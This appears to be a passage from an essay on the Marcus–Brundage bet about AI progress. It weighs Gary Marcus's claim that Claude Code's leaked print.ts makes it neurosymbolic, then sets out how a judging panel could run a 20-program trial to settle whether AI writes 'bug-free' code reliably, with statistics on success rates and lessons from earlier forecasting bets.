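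Marcus's evidence comes from Claude Code's leaked source code. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a central part called print.ts, which has 3,167 lines and 486 points where the program chooses between actions, nested up to 12 deep. He sees this as classical AI that its founders, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, would have recognised at once. He thinks Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right.

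The problem with this argument is that nearly all software consists of such choices. An online shop's rule that orders over £50 ship free is one example. If a few hundred of these rules make a system neurosymbolic, then any online shop with a chatbot is neurosymbolic too.

It would also mean that neurosymbolic AI is nothing new. A reader who broadly sides with Marcus pointed out in the comments that GPT-3 already came with simple text matching to catch forbidden content. If companies have combined language models with hand-written rules since GPT-3, the combination alone can't explain why coding agents became so much better in 2025 and 2026.

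It is also unclear whether Marcus had been arguing for rules of this kind. The essay refers to his 2020 article *The Next Decade in AI*, which called for systems built around knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. A shop program of that sort might store the facts that a returned candle goes back into stock and a used voucher doesn't become valid again, and use them to work out a refund. The rules in print.ts seem to manage the agent's work instead, while most of its knowledge about shops is still in the neural network. Commenters under the essay describe the symbolic parts as a filter that stops wrong output from reaching the user after very wasteful generation, and say that Claude Code doesn't understand what it is doing.

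Marcus would accept some of this. He writes that Claude Code is not close to perfect, that its symbolic code is "a mess", and that neurosymbolic AI is only the first step of the 2020 plan, with three more to come.

His better argument, made only in passing, is that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. A compiler rejects a faulty line every time, and a proof checker never accepts a step because it sounds plausible (barring bugs in the checker). Such tools clearly matter, since the improved Codex of 2021 solved far more problems when tests selected among its programs than when the model's own probabilities did, even though the neural network was the same.

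But the neural networks have also improved. The older models Carlini tried did much worse on the compiler than Opus 4.6, and on MirrorCode the best model of June 2026 scored nearly twice the 30% that Import AI quotes for leading models of a year earlier. Better software around the models could explain some of that gain, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Newer models aren't necessarily bigger, so Marcus could still be right that scaling alone didn't produce the improvement.

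A simple example shows why the credit is so hard to divide. Suppose an older model leaves 100 bugs in a program and a newer one leaves 10. A checker exposes 90% of the bugs, and the agent repairs all of those.

| | Bugs left without the checker | Bugs left with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 10 |
| Newer model | 10 | 1 |

The checker alone cuts the bugs from 100 to 10, as does the better model alone, and together they cut them to one. A reader could credit a tenfold improvement to the symbolic part by comparing the two columns, or to the neural network by comparing the two rows.

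In 2022, Alexander asked Marcus how likely it was that all or most of the first AGI would rest on deep learning. He couldn't get a clear estimate because Marcus doubted that anybody could quantify "most", a doubt Alexander found understandable. The same doubt applies to Claude Code, since there is no obvious way to weigh 3,167 lines of rules against a neural network.

The wagers' terms cover AI of any kind, not only language models, so a hybrid system that reliably wrote bug-free programs would count. Marcus would then have been wrong about when AI could write such code, even if he was right about what it needed to do so.

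The essay should even make him less confident about the coding criterion. In 2022 he doubted AI partly because he thought the field relied too heavily on deep learning and lacked tools for writing verifiable code. If coding agents are now the hybrids he wanted, that reason largely no longer applies. He can still argue that the other three steps of his plan are missing, and that without them agents will keep making mistakes in situations they have rarely seen.

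## How could a panel settle the coding criterion?

A panel could settle the coding criterion with a trial of about 20 programs if it first decided what "bug-free" and "reliably" mean. The trial could give a fairly convincing yes or no on the human-parity and working-program readings. On the strict reading, one bug is enough for a convincing no, but the trial could never give a certain yes.

### What the judges have to work with

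The Musk offer gives a panel almost no guidance. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) called its five conditions "very specific", but Marcus had also left the ground rules to be agreed with Musk, who never replied.

The Marcus–Brundage bet gives its judges wide discretion, a notional budget and months of time, but few instructions. They could hire programmers to look for bugs, run their own trial in early 2028, or decide from other people's results. A 2028 trial would require a system that existed by the end of 2027, so the judges should arrange access to one before its developer replaces it.

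### How the mathematics task got clearer rules

The bet's mathematics task originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed his concerns about this with Davis, who had framed the task. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed the task to proofs that use only theorems and definitions from existing formal libraries, which are collections of mathematics already in that form. A proof also qualifies if the AI can trace it back to such a library by reading at most N extra pages in other papers.

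A ten-page proof may rely on a theorem whose own proof takes 300 pages, none of which anybody has put into checkable form. The original wording didn't make clear whether the AI had to convert those 300 pages too. With the new wording, the judges can test it on the ten pages alone.

The amendment also includes the rule of 20 papers out of 20 and leaves the final decision to the judges. It wasn't quite finished in June 2026, a year and a half after the bet began, because N was still "TBA".

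Marcus and Brundage also clarified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality. But as of late June 2026, they had not clarified the coding task. It too contains an implicit second task, finding out what the user wants. Removing that would make the test much easier, and Marcus's words about a non-expert user suggest that he wanted to include it. The judges could instead limit how long the agent may question the user, much as N limits the extra reading.

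### A trial with 20 programs

A trial on the pattern of the mathematics task might have these rules:

1. The judges collect 200 requests for programs from shopkeepers, dentists, club treasurers and other people who can't program. Two experienced programmers estimate the size of each program, and the judges keep the requests that both put at more than 10,000 lines.
2. The judges draw 20 of these by lot. An interviewer spends a day with each requester and writes down what she wants in awkward situations, such as a customer returning half an order. The judges keep these notes secret.
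3. The agent gets the original request and may question the requester for up to eight hours. No programmer may advise it or correct its code.
4. The agent has $50,000 of computing for each program. It can test and revise its work as often as it likes, but it delivers only one final version.
5. Testers who have not seen the program write 1,000 hidden tests for it, based on the secret notes.
6. Human teams build five of the 20 programs, also drawn by lot, from the same requests and with the same right to ask questions.

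The budget comes from the bet, which allows $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. The coding criterion is one task, so each of the 20 programs gets $50,000 and two and a half working days, enough for the eight hours of questions and for installing the software. One could also read the terms as allowing $1 million for every program, but the total would then be $20 million, which is hardly a "modest" cost.

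The programmers estimate the size in advance, so the result doesn't depend on whether an agent pads its code or writes a shorter program. The agent could use libraries as much as human programmers normally do, but the judges would fail it for gluing together existing code if it delivered a ready-made shop system with a new logo.

The fourth rule resembles one in the Manifold question about refactoring a program of more than 10,000 lines. That question allows one attempt at the final code, with any amount of testing beforehand. Rerunning the system until it succeeds doesn't count, and people may help only when the system asks for something like permission to install software. The question's creator addressed most of these points after a trader asked four questions, such as how many lines a human could change. Marcus and Brundage could save themselves trouble by asking some sceptical programmers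 to look for loopholes in advance.

The third rule would exclude most of the big projects of 2026, including the Bun and LibJS ports, because Sumner and Kling steered their agents throughout.

The hidden tests have to work even though the testers won't know the names of a program's functions or where its buttons are. The judges could therefore require every program to read orders from a simple file and write the results to another. The testers would have to try out by hand any features that can't be tested this way.

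### What counts as a bug, and who decides

A program would have a bug if it departed from the request, from an answer the requester gave, or from the secret notes. Crashing, losing data or getting a sum wrong would also be a bug, even if nobody had mentioned the situation. Anything else would count as a choice the requester had left open.

For the £55 candle order with a £10 voucher, a program that charges for delivery has a bug if the notes say that the voucher doesn't affect delivery, even if the agent never asked. The human teams would face the same notes, and a good consultant would ask. If neither the notes nor the conversation mentions vouchers, charging for delivery and not charging are both acceptable.

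Tests alone would miss too many bugs, so Marcus and Brundage could each appoint a bug hunter. The hunters would get the same number of hours for every program, including those written by humans, to keep the comparison fair, because a longer search finds more bugs in almost any large program. They could use AI tools, but they would have to supply steps that anyone could repeat to reproduce each bug.

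Three arbiters could settle disputes by majority vote. They should see only the running program and the notes, so they don't know whether an agent or a human team wrote the program.

A panel that both bettors accept seems better than the methods considered by the creator of the Manifold question about Marcus's 2029 predictions. He objects to letting people score their own predictions. He is also hesitant to use a language model, since one of the things people are betting on is whether such models make errors, and he points out that traders voting in a poll have a stake in the answer. He settled on "general consensus", which he admits is not well defined, and decided not to bet on the question himself.

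AI models could still help the panel find evidence. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asked two models whether some predictions had come true. They rated a prediction about AI-made games as probably fulfilled, citing games advertised as made almost entirely with AI. The prediction allowed only a single paragraph of human instructions, and the forecaster suspected that most of the games had involved more human work than that. The panel would have the same difficulty if it relied on companies' accounts of programs that agents had supposedly written alone.

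### What a perfect score would prove

An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). A score of 20 out of 20 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 86%. In general, *n* successes in *n* trials put the lower limit at

0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

To show a rate above 95%, the judges would need 59 programs without a failure. For 99% they would need 299.

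A rule of 20 out of 20 is also hard on good systems. The table compares it with a rule that allows one failure.

| True success rate | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

An agent that gets 95% of programs right would fail the stricter rule nearly two times out of three. The looser rule would pass it more often, but would also pass more than a third of the agents that get 90% right. The judges can't avoid both mistakes with only 20 programs, so they should choose the rule before they see the results.

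These figures measure the share of programs that succeed, not how often a single program goes wrong. A program that passes all 1,000 of its hidden tests could still get up to about 0.3% of orders wrong, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of tests passed.

Rare bugs could go undetected in the trial. Suppose that each of the 20 programs has one bug, which affects one order in 10,000. If the tests are like randomly chosen orders, the trial's 20,000 tests would trigger these bugs twice on average, with about a 14% chance (*e*<sup>−2</sup>) of never triggering any. In that case, an agent that left a bug in every program would get a perfect score.

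The judges could estimate what share of bugs their checks miss by planting some. Before the trial, a programmer could put 100 known bugs into existing programs and give the programs to the testers and hunters. If they found 90, the judges could assume that the testers and hunters would miss at least a tenth of the agent's bugs. The true share is probably higher, because planted bugs tend to be simpler than those that come from misunderstanding a customer.

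### Three verdicts on the same results

In one invented outcome, the testers and hunters find no bugs in 13 of the agent's 20 programs. The other seven have 12 bugs between them, all small, such as a misaligned total on a printed invoice. All 20 programs do what the requesters wanted in ordinary use. For the five programs that human teams also built, the arbiters confirm these numbers of bugs:

| Program | Agent | Human team |
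|---|---|---|
| Appointments for a dentist | 0 | 2 |
| Online candle shop | 1 | 3 |
| Stock control for a bicycle repairer | 0 | 1 |
| Membership fees for a choir | 3 | 1 |
| Rota for a care home | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **9** |

The agent clearly fails on the strict reading, with at most 13 successes out of 20. Nobody found a bug in those 13 programs, but they may still contain some.

On the working-program reading it passes with 20 out of 20.

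The agent passes on the human-parity reading if the judges compare total bugs, because it had 4 and the human teams had 9. It fails if it must match the human team on every program, because it did worse on the choir's fees program. The totals are weak evidence that the agent is more careful than the teams. If each of the 13 bugs had been equally likely to appear in the agent's version or the team's, the agent would have had four or fewer about 13% of the time. But parity requires only that the agent do no worse, so a panel could reasonably accept this result.

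The same trial therefore produces a no, a yes or a probable yes, depending on how the criterion is read. The disagreement is about what Marcus meant, so more programs and better tests wouldn't remove it. The panel, or preferably Marcus and Brundage, should choose a reading before anyone knows which side it favours.

### Bets with exact numbers

In April 2022, a month before Marcus wrote to Musk, the AI forecasters Barnett and Besiroglu offered a much more precise bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them, at even odds by the start of 2026 or at 3:1 in their own favour by the start of 2030. Barnett later put Marcus's five predictions on Metaculus.

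Most of the milestones were scores. AI had to get more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator. It had to solve more than 80% of the hardest part of APPS, a set of programming problems, by writing one program per problem that passed every test. The robot that put away dishes had to have an error rate below 1% and take less than 120% of the average human time. Marcus set no such figure for "reliably". Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 flawless runs, which is feasible with dishes but hardly feasible with 10,000-line programs.

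Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Tamay Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett didn't think he had formally lost yet, but he expected to lose and thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

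The bet ended without a dispute, but the benchmark scores had not measured what Barnett wanted them to. He had believed that MATH was difficult because its creators and others said it was. When he downloaded it, after AI scores on it had suddenly jumped, he found that many of the problems, about 80% by his later estimate, only required putting numbers into a formula. He also learned from DeepMind's AlphaCode paper that a program could pass all the APPS tests for a problem and still be incorrect.

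He said he had made mistakes in almost every milestone, but he still thought he was right about the dishes. Losing the bet didn't persuade him that AI was about to transform the world, and his median date for that was 2047. He had bet on test scores as a stand-in for a larger change, and the scores rose before that change came.

A question with precise terms can also fail to produce a result. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) used an exact threshold, a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Metaculus annulled the question and gave no reason beside the result. The problem was probably the word "deem", because the question depended on a judgement that officials might never make.

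### Bets with broad wording

Metaculus's question about 50,000-line programs also had a number, but the rest of its wording was loose. LordNPython opened it on 13 June 2023, asking when a "free and public" AI would write "working" programs of that length. The 38 forecasters' median date was 28 July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 25 June 2024, and the question page doesn't explain why.

Metaculus calls a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is poorly defined. It commonly annuls questions that were underspecified or relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Underspecification seems the more likely reason here, since "free" and "working" are vague and no AI was close to writing 50,000 lines in June 2024.

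If the question had stayed open, people would probably be arguing about it now. Carlini's compiler is twice the required length and appeared five months before the median date, but it cost nearly $20,000 in computing and couldn't compile every project.

Metaculus compares a question's terms to a legal contract and considers it unfair if two careful readers interpret them differently. It also warns against questions that can realistically resolve only one way. The coding criterion, read strictly, comes close to this, because one bug is enough to prove a no but there is no way to prove a yes.

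Metaculus's open question on the coding criterion, which stood at 95% in September 2025, may face this problem. In its advice on question writing, Metaculus says it rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Nobody can check 20 large programs in that time, so the staff would presumably have to rely on somebody else's trial.

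Broad wording can still work if somebody has the authority to interpret it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "selling" or "a restaurant". An arbiter settled the dispute by making the terms more precise, but had to define "regularly" when the evidence was already available. The word "reliably" could cause similar trouble for Marcus and Brundage.

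Litt, who wanted the mathematics task narrowed, chose very broad terms for his own bet. In March 2025 he gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt himself judges the quality. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Letting a bettor judge suits cases where the other side trusts him to rule against himself. It also preserves the bet's meaning, since nobody can win with a paper that scores well on a checklist but that Litt finds dull.

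A single judge can also reach a verdict that others would dispute. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* described an AI that takes tasks from emails or a specification, edits the code, writes tests, submits the changes and discusses them with managers. The market resolved "no" on 6 January, although coding agents could already do most of those steps. The "no" is defensible if the AI had to replace a junior programmer entirely, but the description doesn't clearly require that.

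### Numbers or judgement

Numerical criteria are easier to settle, but they can produce a winner whom nobody thinks was right. In a later instalment of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander reports that prediction market users now have a rude name for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality of the rules. Here, an agent could write 20 excellent programs and fail because one had only 9,900 lines, or Marcus could lose because an agent passed 20 sets of weak tests with programs that no shopkeeper would keep.

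The best arrangement for the coding criterion is probably to fix the numbers in advance and let the panel overrule them for stated reasons. The amended mathematics task already works this way, with 20 papers, a pass mark and final discretion for the judges. Barnett's experience suggests trying the test before relying on it. If the judges ran a pilot with three or four programs in 2027, they would find out whether the requests were too easy and whether the tests let faulty programs through.

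The full trial would cost far more than the bet is worth. If a human team needs ten engineer-weeks for each of five programs, at $4,000 a week, their work alone would cost $200,000, about nine times the $22,000 that the two men have pledged to charity. The agent's computing could cost as much as $1 million, though probably much less at 2026 prices. The terms don't cover who would pay for this, so the judges may have to make do with a smaller trial or published benchmarks.

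They can save money by judging the other nine tasks first, because the coding criterion affects who wins only if AI has done exactly seven of those nine. With the same illustrative chances as before (90% for each ordinary task and 10% for each prize-winning feat), the panel would need to rule on code only about 14% of the time.
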